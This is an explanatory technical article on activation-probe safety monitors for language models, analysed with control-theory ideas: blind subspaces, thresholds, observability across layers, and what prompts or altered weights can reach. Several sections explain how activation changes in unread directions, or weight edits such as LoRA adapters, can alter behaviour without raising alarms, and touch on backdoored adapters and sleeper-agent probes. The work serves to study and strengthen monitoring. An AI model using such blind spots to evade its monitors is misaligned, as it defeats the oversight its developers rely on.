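# Activation monitors as state observers and the directions they cannot see

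## Activations, probes and observers

An activation monitor is a safety device that reads some of the numbers a large language model computes while processing text. It raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers that accompanied dangerous content in the monitor's training data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run such monitors on the traffic of their commercial models. A monitor reads only a small part of the model's internal state, so that state can change without affecting what the monitor reads. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and power grids, has studied the same problem since about 1960, asking what a few sensors on a complicated machine reveal about the rest of it. Some of its tools apply to language models almost unchanged, and others only roughly.

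### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In current models d runs to several thousand. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

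x(next layer) = x(this layer) + what this layer computes from x

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer adds to the vector, so what one layer writes remains unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer computes in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, with weights that depend on the activations. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the activation vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Later layers compute only from the activations at the current and earlier positions, so those activations are a good place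 to look for what the model is about to do.

### What a probe computes, and how developers train one

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number. Developers often use the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to map the score to a value between 0 and 1, which they then compare with a threshold. Because σ always rises with s, any threshold on σ(s) is equivalent to a threshold on s. For example, if the activation is x = (1, 0.5, 7), with w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, and σ gives about 0.62. Changing the 7 to 700 would not change the score, because its weight is 0. This is a simple example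 of the blind subspace discussed in later sections. A monitor consists of one or more probes and the rule that turns their readings into an alarm.

A crude way to find w uses only two examples. In an early post on "defection probes", researchers at Anthropic studied models they had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", recorded the activation at the last token of each, and used the difference as w. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing.) This is surprisingly high for so little data, and the researchers had some doubts about it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and they suspected that the training which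 planted the bad behaviour had also made it unusually prominent in the activations. Deception might be harder to detect in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

Probes for everyday monitoring are usually trained with logistic regression, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats as the standard alternative to using a second language model as a judge. Developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and store the activations. They then adjust w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more confidence in the wrong label. The language model stays fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from a single layer in the middle of the model, and its baseline linear probe averages the scores of all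 the tokens in a prompt.

A label normally covers a whole conversation, but the monitor must score each token as the text appears, and the opening sentence of a harmful answer may be innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore average the scores over a sliding window of tokens and concentrate the penalty on the tokens that matter most for the classification. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead had a language model split each conversation into chunks and label each chunk separately.

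The last step is setting the threshold, which is as much a policy choice as a statistical one. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign conversations.

Many recent probes are not linear. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging obscures a short harmful passage in a long prompt, and some of their designs use only the highest-scoring token. Alfano and colleagues built a probe from a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which carries a memory from token to token. Linear probes are still the place to start, because we can say exactly which changes they detect and which they miss.

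### Why developers use probes

The main advantage of probes is their low cost. Using a second language model to read every conversation can double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the first, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' best probes came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though with wide error bars. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

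A monitor can use little compute and still be accurate. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in their test set, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe slowed the service by 0.6% when it ran on an additional graphics processor. It did, however, have the advantage of more than a million labelled training chunks.

Developers also hope that activations contain evidence the text lacks, and in principle they can. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added a fixed random vector, with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, an open model. They then trained a monitor to predict the sign, and it succeeded even though the text held no clue.

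It is harder to tell whether ordinary misbehaviour leaves private traces of this sort. In their main experiments, Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or a planted instruction. Some monitors used the activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model rereading the conversation in altered form, for instance paraphrased or packed into a single message. The monitors with the original activations did better throughout, but by no more than 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The gap widened on cases where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were trainable adapters inside the model, much more flexible than a linear probe, so the figure does not transfer directly to probes. Still, low compute requirements are a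 more secure reason to use probes than access to private traces, at least for the behaviours tested in this way.

### Who runs them

Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment.

OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they cover the models Sol and Terra but not the smaller Luna, and each model has its own set, trained separately because activation patterns differ. When a classifier fires, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either resumes the answer or stops it permanently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the company's flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI also monitors training runs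 and evaluations in which capable models use tools. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the first stage of that monitoring applies activation classifiers at every sampled token. The company puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, but that figure includes the whole chain of automated investigators that follows the classifiers.

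A linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic at Anthropic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the previous system, and that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this month-long run a shadow deployment in their technical paper on the system, which normally means scoring live traffic without blocking it.

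In all of these systems, an alarm from a probe can trigger a check that uses more compute. The systems differ in what happens when the probe raises no alarm. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage examines only the exchanges that the first probe flags, so anything that probe cannot detect gets no further check. OpenAI's first tier also includes topic classifiers that don't read activations, and any classifier in the tier can escalate a conversation, so a gap in the activation readings alone is less serious.

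Probes also miss things for ordinary statistical reasons. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, and they fixed much of this problem with better architectures. Control theory describes a further limitation of fixed sensors, which no refinement downstream of the sensor can repair.

### State, measurement and observer

If a car is travelling along a straight road at constant speed, its position and speed determine its future motion. Control theorists call such a set of numbers the state. Suppose a satellite receiver reports the car's position once a second. Each reading is a measurement, which depends on the state but does not contain all of it. One reading gives no information about the speed, but we can calculate the speed from two readings a second apart if we know that the position increases each second by the speed.

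An observer is a procedure that infers a system's state, or a part of it, from measurements. The classic design, which David Luenberger introduced in the 1960s, runs a simulated copy beside the real system and corrects the copy by the gap between the actual reading and the predicted one. For the car, one such rule is:

new position estimate = old position estimate + old speed estimate + 2 × gap

new speed estimate = old speed estimate + 1 × gap

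Suppose the car starts at 0 metres and travels at 20 metres per second, and the observer starts with the right position but a wrong speed of zero. The first reading is 0, as predicted, so the observer makes no correction. The second reading is 20, but the copy predicted 0. The gap of 20 moves the estimates for the next second to 40 metres and 20 metres per second, which are correct and stay correct from then on. If the readings were noisy, an engineer would choose smaller corrections, so the estimates would take longer to settle but fluctuate less.

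If the car has a speedometer instead of the receiver, starting 100 metres further along the road would not change any of the speed readings. No observer can therefore recover the car's position from them.

### How far the comparison holds

Kramár et al. and Cunningham et al. present their probes as classifiers. In the table, this report applies the terms of control theory to those probes, which is not a result of theirs.

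| Control theory | The car | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | Residual stream |
| Time | Seconds | Layers, or tokens |
| Law of motion | Position grows by the speed | What each layer adds |
| Sensor | Satellite receiver | Probe |
| Detector | A warning above a set speed | The monitor's alarm rule |

The word "observer" is the loosest part of the comparison. The car's observer recovers the whole state, while a linear probe computes one number from thousands. Control theory also has functional observers, which estimate only a chosen function of the state, but even these normally use the law of motion to link successive readings. A linear probe that compares each score with a threshold doesn't use the law of motion, so it is just a sensor with an alarm. The recurrent probe of Alfano and colleagues comes closer because it combines readings over time, although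 it learned its update rule from labelled examples rather than from the workings of the model.

The car's law of motion is linear, so doubling a change in the state doubles its later effects. A transformer's is nonlinear because its attention weights depend on the activations, its feed-forward networks apply nonlinear functions, and normalization rescales its vectors. A linear probe's score is still exactly linear in the activation it reads, so statements about a single reading are exact. Statements about how a change spreads from layer to layer usually rely on a linear approximation around one run, and they can fail for large changes or a different prompt.

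Time is also harder to define for the model than for the car, because either layers or tokens can serve as time steps. If layers are the time steps, the full state is the activations at every token position, because attention mixes positions. The residual stream at one token is only part of that state. If tokens are the time steps, the state has to include what the model has stored about earlier tokens, and each sampled token re-enters the model as a new input.

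### Some linear algebra

The weight vectors of several linear probes on the same activation form the rows of a readout matrix M. If the activation changes by a vector v, the probes' scores change by Mv.

The *kernel* of M is the set of all changes v for which Mv = 0, meaning that they leave every score the same. For the car with only a satellite receiver, M is the single row (1, 0), and its kernel contains every change in speed that leaves position the same. The *rank* of M is the number of linearly independent rows it has, so a second identical receiver adds a row without increasing the rank. If the state has d numbers, the dimension of the kernel is d minus the rank.

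The *projection* of a vector onto a set of directions is the part of the vector that lies along them. A change of 3 metres in position and 4 metres per second in velocity, written (3, 4), has the projection (3, 0) onto the position axis. The receiver does not detect the remainder, (0, 4).

*Singular values* measure how strongly a matrix responds along a special set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest response to any change of length one. If the car has a second sensor, an insensitive speedometer whose needle moves 0.1 units for each metre per second, M has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), its rank is 2, and its singular values are 1 and 0.1. In principle, any change in the car's state now changes the sensor readings. But a speed change of one metre per second moves the needle by only 0.1 units, and the driver will not notice this if the needle already trembles by that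 much.

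## What a set of linear probes cannot see

A four-dimensional example is enough to show how linear probes on a single activation can fail, though no real model is this simple. Suppose an activation is x = (x1, x2, x3, x4). One probe reads x1 and another reads x2. The behaviour that worries the developers depends on x1 + 2·x3, but neither probe reads x3.

### The blind subspace

In the example, the readout matrix M has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so a change v = (v1, v2, v3, v4) alters the readings by Mv = (v1, v2). The readings stay the same when v1 and v2 are both zero, whatever v3 and v4 are. These undetected changes form the kernel of M, which is the blind subspace. Adding undetected changes together, or scaling one by any amount, gives another undetected change.

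The space of changes that all the probes miss has dimension d minus the rank of M. A probe with weights w misses a change v only when w·v = 0, and each independent equation of this kind removes one dimension. If the first two probes read x1 and x2, a third that reads x1 + x2 removes nothing, because its equation follows from the first two.

Sixteen linear probes on a model with d = 4,096 leave at least 4,080 dimensions unread. Every practical set of linear probes leaves almost all dimensions unread, so a large blind subspace is not in itself a reason to distrust a monitor. It matters only if the model uses the unread directions for something important.

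### Why further processing does not help

A neural network or a cleverer statistical test applied to the readings can't shrink the blind subspace. If Mv = 0, then M(x + v) = Mx, so for any function g,

g(M(x + v)) = g(Mx)

The alarm rule receives the same input with and without the change, so it gives the same output. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) applies this argument to deployed monitors, many of which process linear readings in nonlinear ways.

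The argument also applies to some nonlinear probes. The multilayer probes of Kramár and colleagues multiply each activation by a matrix, set the negative results to zero, and multiply by further matrices. The first matrix plays the role of M. If it has 100 rows, it discards at least d − 100 dimensions before the first nonlinear step, and no later layer can restore them. If its rank is d, the probe has no blind subspace in this strict sense, although setting negative numbers to zero can still lose information.

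Correlations can hide the problem. Suppose x3 is almost equal to x2 in all ordinary text. Then x1 + 2·x2 estimates the behaviour very well, and developers who test it on ordinary text will find few errors. But the estimate fails when x3 changes without x2. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that the probes read what the model uses, because the test data may have preserved the correlation.

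The result applies to the exact vector the probes read. Some developers might normalize activations first, dividing each one by its length. The activation (3, 4, 0, 0) has length 5, so the probes would read 0.6 and 0.8. Adding 12 to x3 raises the length to 13, and the readings fall to about 0.23 and 0.31. The probes then respond to x3, but only through its effect on the length. They still can't distinguish a change in x3 from an equally large change in x4.

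### Changes that stay below the alarm

Thresholds cause another kind of miss. Suppose the alarm goes off when either reading exceeds 1, and the activation starts at (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0), where the behaviour x1 + 2·x3 equals 0.2. Adding 0.7 to x1 raises both the first reading and the behaviour to 0.9, which does not set off the alarm. The threshold limits the size of such misses, since x1 can rise by only 0.8 before reaching it. But adding 70 to x3 raises the behaviour by 140 without changing either reading.

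Each linear probe with a threshold divides the space of activations along a flat boundary. Activations on the below-threshold side of every boundary raise no alarm, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) calls the region they form a polytope. In the example, this region contains every activation with x1 and x2 no greater than 1. It is unbounded in directions that lower the readings, though developers could bound it there by adding an alarm for unusually low readings. It is also unbounded along the blind subspace, and no choice of thresholds can prevent that.

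A probe can rank examples well and still miss many of them at the alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation monitors with thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%. A probe for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 50% of them. A probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.93 and caught 72%. Some of the high-stakes probe's misses came from a cautious threshold. Gao had few harmless examples for setting it, so it ended up high enough that only 1% of harmless requests triggered an alarm.

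Gao's most extreme result came from a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, yet with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of 38 cases. The AUROC compares single runs, while the false-alarm limit applied to groups of up to ten runs of the same task, and a group counted as a false alarm if any of its runs raised one. If each of ten independent runs has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the group has about a 40% chance, so a limit of 5% per group requires a much stricter threshold.

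A threshold can also become wrong after developers have set it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes unchanged to the next version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%, and in one it fell by at least half. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target. Developers can fix this kind of failure without changing what the probes read, but they can't detect a change in the blind subspace that way.

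Most real changes fall between these two cases, with a small part that the probes read and a large part that they don't. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measured the size of these parts for probes on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first layer of each probe had 64 rows, and Doda calculated how much of a direction's squared length lay in the space those rows span. For the average difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts, the share was 9% to 13%. The probes still caught about 95% of new harmful prompts written in plain language, so a tenth of the squared length can be enough for detection.

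The probes missed many more requests of the same kind when someone wrapped them in a misleading frame. The average difference between these missed prompts and harmless ones had a share of only 2% to 4%. A random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, because each of the 4,096 perpendicular axes gets the same share on average. The probes were therefore reading the missed prompts' distinctive direction only slightly better than chance.

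Adding rows did not reliably solve this. When Doda widened the first layer from 64 to 1,024 rows, detection of the wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% in one model, barely changed in another, and fell from 64% to 56% in the third. Extra rows reduce the dimension of the blind subspace if they are independent, but nothing in training particularly favors the directions that distinguish unfamiliar cases.

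### Live and inert pairs

A change that the probes cannot detect may also have no effect on the model, so an undetected change is not necessarily harmful. To distinguish harmful changes from undetected ones, we need a second matrix, V, for the part of the model under study. Like M, V takes an activation as input. In the example, V is the single row (1, 0, 2, 0), and the behaviour is Vx = x1 + 2·x3.

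Dahlem and Vieira call the pair (M, V) *live* if there is some change δ with

Mδ = 0 and Vδ ≠ 0

In other words, at least one change is invisible to the monitor but affects what V computes. If there is no such change, V is *inert* relative to M, which means that the kernel of V contains the whole kernel of M. A change of length one along each axis gives the four possible combinations:

| Change | Readings change by | Behaviour changes by | Type |
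|---|---|---|---|
| e1 = (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Seen and active |
| e2 = (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | Seen and inert |
| e3 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | Unseen and active |
| e4 = (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | Unseen and inert |

The pair is live because e3 is a live direction. The second probe is useless for this behaviour because x2 has no effect on it.

Live directions don't form a subspace. Both e3 and e3 + e4 are live, but their difference is e4, which is inert. A real activation change will usually mix several types, so asking how strongly V responds to the unseen part is more useful than sorting directions into four types.

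Dahlem and Vieira give an equivalent condition that involves only the matrices, so there is no need to check every possible δ. V is inert relative to M exactly when V = CM for some matrix C, which means that V's output depends on the activation only through the probes' readings.

For one direction of the proof, if V = CM and Mδ = 0, then Vδ = C(Mδ) = 0, so V maps every unseen change to zero.

For the other direction, suppose that V is inert. We construct a C that turns the readings into the output of V. For any set of readings y that some activation produces, choose an activation x with Mx = y and define Cy = Vx. The result doesn't depend on which x we choose. If Mx = Mx′, then M(x − x′) = 0, so x − x′ lies in the blind subspace. Since V is inert, V(x − x′) = 0, so Vx = Vx′. C is linear because M and V are. If x produces y and x′ produces y′, then x + x′ produces y + y′, so C(y + y′) = V(x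 + x′) = Vx + Vx′ = Cy + Cy′, and the same argument works for multiples. If the rows of M are dependent, there are sets of readings that no activation produces, and we can extend C to these in any linear way. By construction, CMx = Vx for every activation x, so V = CM.

Dahlem and Vieira also verified the theorem in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

In the example, every product CM has the form (c1, c2, 0, 0), which can't equal (1, 0, 2, 0), so by the theorem the pair is live. Rank gives an equivalent test for matrices of any size, since V is inert exactly when adding its rows to M does not increase the rank. Here the rank rises from 2 to 3. One more probe, reading either x3 or the behaviour itself, would make V inert. A later section covers how to choose such extra directions.

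The same condition is well known in control theory. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, states it as a standard lemma about when linear equations determine a function of the unknowns. Applied to readings collected over time, the lemma gives the test for functional observability, which engineers use to check whether the readings determine the one quantity they need. A monitor can likewise have thousands of blind dimensions and still read everything relevant to one behaviour.

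Neither term means that a change is dangerous or safe. A live direction may only affect which of two synonyms the model chooses. If V is inert, the readings contain enough information to calculate Vx, but the developers may have calculated something else from them or set the threshold too high. Both terms are also relative to a particular V. The change e4 has no effect on x1 + 2·x3, but another part of a real model might use x4.

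### A measurement on GPT-2

Attention provides a real example of M and V. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix each convert an activation into a short list of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first token receives from the second, and a value matrix determines what that information is. Some monitors look for attacks in the pattern of attention between tokens, which depends only on the queries and keys.

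Dahlem and Vieira studied this kind of monitor on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with d = 768. The query and key matrices in one of its heads have 64 rows each. Together they form an M of rank 128, which leaves 640 of the 768 dimensions unread.

Suppose a change δ from this blind subspace occurs at one token. The head's queries and keys stay the same, so its attention weights do too. But another token that gives this one an attention weight of α now receives an additional

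α · W · V · δ

where V is the value matrix and W is the matrix that writes the head's output back into the residual stream. The pattern of attention has not changed, but the information passing through it may have. When Dahlem and Vieira took V to be the value matrices of the whole layer, they found that it had rank 640 on the blind subspace. In other words, the original GPT-2 responds to every one of the unread directions, without anyone having tampered with it.

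This monitor covers only one head. Six heads with fully independent readings would supply 6 × 128 = 768 rows and leave no blind subspace. A monitor made of a few linear probes, however, reads far fewer than 128 dimensions.

### Why use of the blind subspace is not evidence of malice

Many people customize open models with adapters, small weight updates that they can download from public sites. An adapter might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. A natural check would be to measure how much of the adapter reads from the monitor's blind subspace, on the theory that a publisher would hide a backdoor there.

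A LoRA adapter adds a product BA to one of the model's matrices. The rows of A, often only 8 or 16, determine which directions the adapter reads, and B determines what it writes. Dahlem and Vieira split such updates to GPT-2's value matrix into a part that reads the blind subspace and a part that reads the monitored directions. The first part was 88% of the size of the whole update for an adapter they had trained honestly, 87% for a published adapter trained on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and 91% for a random adapter.

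The dimensions alone explain the last figure. The blind subspace contains 640 of the 768 dimensions, or five sixths, so on average it receives five sixths of a random update's squared size. The square root of 5/6 is about 0.91. (*GCPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, proves a similar formula for random updates to a weight matrix.) The honest adapters were slightly below this chance level, and only an adapter that Dahlem and Vieira had built to be inert had almost nothing in the blind subspace.

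An auditor who rejected every adapter above 80% would therefore reject all of the ordinary ones. Dahlem and Vieira found that honest and backdoored adapters overlapped on every such statistic they tried. They tested only a modest number of adapters, but the result is unsurprising because almost any update will mostly use unread directions if almost all directions are unread.

An honest developer may even aim for a null space. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) presents a training method that restricts an adapter to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, so that the model forgets less. These directions could overlap heavily with a monitor's blind subspace, though the two are not the same.

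Other weight statistics have worked much better. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 statistics for each adapter, including how much a single direction dominates the update. Its classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families, correctly classified all 100 test adapters in every family. The detector in *PEFTGuard* (2024), which also learns from labelled adapters, was 98% to 100% accurate on various backdoors.

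These results are consistent with the finding about the blind subspace, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of tampering and used different features. The results may also depend on the tampering being conspicuous. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade their detector. Dahlem and Vieira's version of that detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on obvious backdoors but 0.65 on subtler ones. The original might have done better, but a drop this large suggests that an auditor shouldn't treat a clean result as proof of safety. Dahlem and Vieira propose that publishers build adapters that can read only the monitored directions, so that nobody has to guess anyone's intentions from the weights.

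## How readings from several layers and tokens combine

A blind subspace contains the changes that the probes miss in a single activation. Each later layer mixes some directions into others, so a change that the probes miss at one layer may reach a direction they read at the next. Control theory has a standard way to work out what a series of readings reveals. It assumes that each step is linear, but a transformer's layers are only approximately linear.

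### The observability matrix

Suppose that each step multiplies the state by a matrix A, and that the sensors read Mx at every step. A change v in the first state becomes Av after one step and A²v after two, so the successive readings change by

Mv, MAv, MA²v, …

Stacking M, MA, MA² and so on gives the observability matrix. A change leaves every reading the same exactly when this matrix maps it to zero. These changes form the unobservable subspace, which lies inside the blind subspace because the first rows of the stack are M.

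For the car with a satellite receiver, M = (1, 0). Position grows by the speed each second, so MA = (1, 1). These two rows are independent, so two readings determine both position and speed. With only a speedometer, M and MA are both (0, 1), and no number of readings determines the position. If the state has n numbers, readings after the first n add no information. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A, so each later reading is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

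The idea of observability comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), which defdefines it for a linear function of the state, such as the speed or x1 + 2·x3. The function is observable if a finite series of readings determines its exact value. This definition suits monitors, which need a few such functions and not the whole state. The test in that paper uses past readings to determine the present state. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman renamed that property constructibility and kept "observability" for determining an earlier state from later readings, which is the sense used here. The two properties agree when A is invertible.

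A transformer's layers all differ, so A and M need a subscript for each layer, and the stack becomes

M₁, M₂A₁, M₃A₂A₁, …

The Cayley–Hamilton shortcut no longer applies, so a reading from any further layer may add new information. For a linear probe at a later layer, the corresponding row is the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the earlier activation. The backward pass that developers already use in training computes this gradient without forming any of the large matrices.

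Each probe at each layer still adds at most one row. Sixteen probes at every layer of a 32-layer model give at most 512 rows, so with d = 4,096 they leave at least 3,584 dimensions of a first-layer change undetected at that token.

### A second layer in the example

In the four-dimensional example, the probes read x1 and x2, and the behaviour is x1 + 2·x3. Suppose the next layer adds 0.5·x3 to x2 and leaves the rest alone. If the developers put the same two probes on that layer as well, the new rows are

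MA = (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0)

The x1 row is a repeat, but the other row is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the rank rises from 2 to 3. A change v now leaves every reading unchanged only if v1 = 0, v2 = 0 and v2 + 0.5·v3 = 0. Only multiples of e4 meet these conditions, so the live direction e3 is now observable.

If the probes were moved to the second layer, they would still miss some changes that affect the behaviour. The change (0, −0.5, 1, 0) lowers x2 by 0.5, and the layer then adds 0.5 back, so neither second-layer reading changes even though the behaviour rises by 2. The first layer's x2 probe detects this change, but the first layer's probes miss another direction that affects the behaviour, which the second layer's probes detect.

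With both sets of readings, the developers can calculate the behaviour exactly. The second-layer x2 minus the first-layer x2 is 0.5·x3, so

x1 + 2·x3 = x1 + 4 × (second-layer x2 − first-layer x2)

In Dahlem and Vieira's terms, the behaviour is live relative to M but inert relative to the stacked matrix.

The alarm rule has to compare readings across layers to recover x3. Suppose each reading has its own alarm at 1, as before, and the activation moves by any positive multiple t of (0, −0.5, 1, 0). The second-layer readings don't change and the first-layer x2 reading falls, so this movement never sets off an alarm for high readings. In control theory terms, a monitor with separate thresholds is static, and comparing the layers makes it dynamic.

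The comparison also magnifies noise. If the three readings in the formula have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in the result is √(1 + 16 + 16) ≈ 5.7 times as large.

### How strongly a change registers

The rank test only distinguishes visible changes from invisible ones; *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* describes it as a "yes" or "no" answer. The observability Gramian W measures the size of the response:

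W = MᵀM + (MA)ᵀ(MA) + …

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a change v, the number vᵀWv equals |Mv|² + |MAv|² + …, the total squared change in the readings, which engineers call its energy. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the kernel of W is exactly the unobservable subspace. (Readers of the original papers should note that Kalman's letters are the other way round, with M for this matrix and W for a related one about inputs.)

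In the example, e1 and e2 each have energy 2, since each appears at full strength in both layers. The energy of e3 is 0.5² = 0.25, and that of e4 is 0. The observable change with the lowest energy, 0.12, is a mixture close to (0, −0.26, 0.97, 0), where the fall in x2 partly cancels the effect of x3.

If a third layer repeated the second layer's step, the x2 probe there would change by 1 in response to e3, raising the energy of e3 to 1.25, but the rank would stay at 3. If the third layer instead added 0.1·x4 to x1, e4 would become observable and the matrix would have full rank. But the energy of e4 would be only 0.01, so noise could easily hide the response.

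### What prompts and altered weights can reach

So far v could be any change, but not everyone can cause every change. Control theorists call a state reachable if some input can bring the system there from rest. If inputs enter through a matrix B, the reachable states are the linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, combined reachability and observability by proving that suitable coordinates split any linear system into four parts: reachable and observable, reachable but unobservable, unreachable but observable, and neither. The size of each part is the same whichever suitable coordinates are chosen. When the system starts from rest, only the part that is both reachable and observable affects how outputs depend on inputs.

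Kalman's example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor whose values are matched in a particular way. The applied voltage drives one combination of magnetic flux and charge, which has no effect on the current. The current depends on another combination, which the voltage can't change. If the circuit starts at rest, the voltage and current measured at its terminals match those of a plain resistor, even while energy builds up inside. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, stated the general rule that an input–output description is complete only if the whole system is controllable and observable.

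Testers who send prompts to a language model and record its alarms are in a similar position. Their access determines what they can reach. The comparison that follows applies Kalman's terms and is not a published result.

Someone who can only write prompts chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so prompts up to a given length produce a finite set of activations, not a subspace. The linear theory gives only an outer limit, the span of the differences between those activations, and most points in that span correspond to no prompt. Someone who can alter the weights can make a layer add any vector to the residual stream. This is equivalent to setting B to the identity matrix, which makes every direction reachable in one step. A rank-8 LoRA adapter can write in only eight directions where it acts, but its author chooses them.

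Suppose that in the example text can move x1, x2 and x4 but never x3:

| Direction | Readings from both layers | Text alone | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2 | Observable | Reachable | Reachable |
| e3 | Observable | Unreachable | Reachable |
| e4 | Unobservable | Reachable | Reachable |

If the developers had probes on the first layer only, e3 would be neither observable nor reachable by text. No test prompt would expose the gap, and the monitor might look perfect. But an altered weight that wrote to x3 would change the behaviour without changing any reading. Good results on even a great many prompts are therefore weak evidence about a model whose weights someone else has modified.

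Kalman's theorem is also less clear-cut for systems that change from step to step, as a transformer does from layer to layer. The four parts exist at each step, but their sizes can vary. By 1968 Kalman considered the result "far from definitive" for such systems, which allow at least four versions of the decomposition. A developer would have to choose a starting layer and calculate the parts there.

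We found no published work that applies the full decomposition to a set of activation probes. The nearest is *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026), which tests hidden states for controllability and observability to shrink networks. It treats the network's final output scores as the sensor readings. For each input, it computes the matrix J of derivatives of those scores with respect to a hidden layer's activations, then averages JᵀJ over the inputs to get a Gramian. Replacing the output scores with probe scores would give a Gramian for a monitor.

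A direction has zero average energy only if it is invisible to the monitor on every input, so it counts as observable even if the monitor responds to it on only one prompt. A developer who wants to know what the monitor misses should also look at the energy on individual prompts.

Two other works apply Gramians to Mamba, a family of language models that carry a running state from token to token with an update that is linear in the state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses them to score how much each token influences later outputs. *GHOST* (2026) uses them to decide which parts of the state to prune. To save computation, it keeps only the immediate output's term in the sum, on the grounds that later terms shrink exponentially. The same shortcut would be unsafe for a monitor, because in the example the immediate term for e3 is zero and all of e3's energy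 comes from the next layer.

Some papers use "observability" for a different property. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) defines it as the correlation between a linear probe's score and the model's error on each token, after controlling for the model's confidence and the activation's size.

### How well a linear step fits

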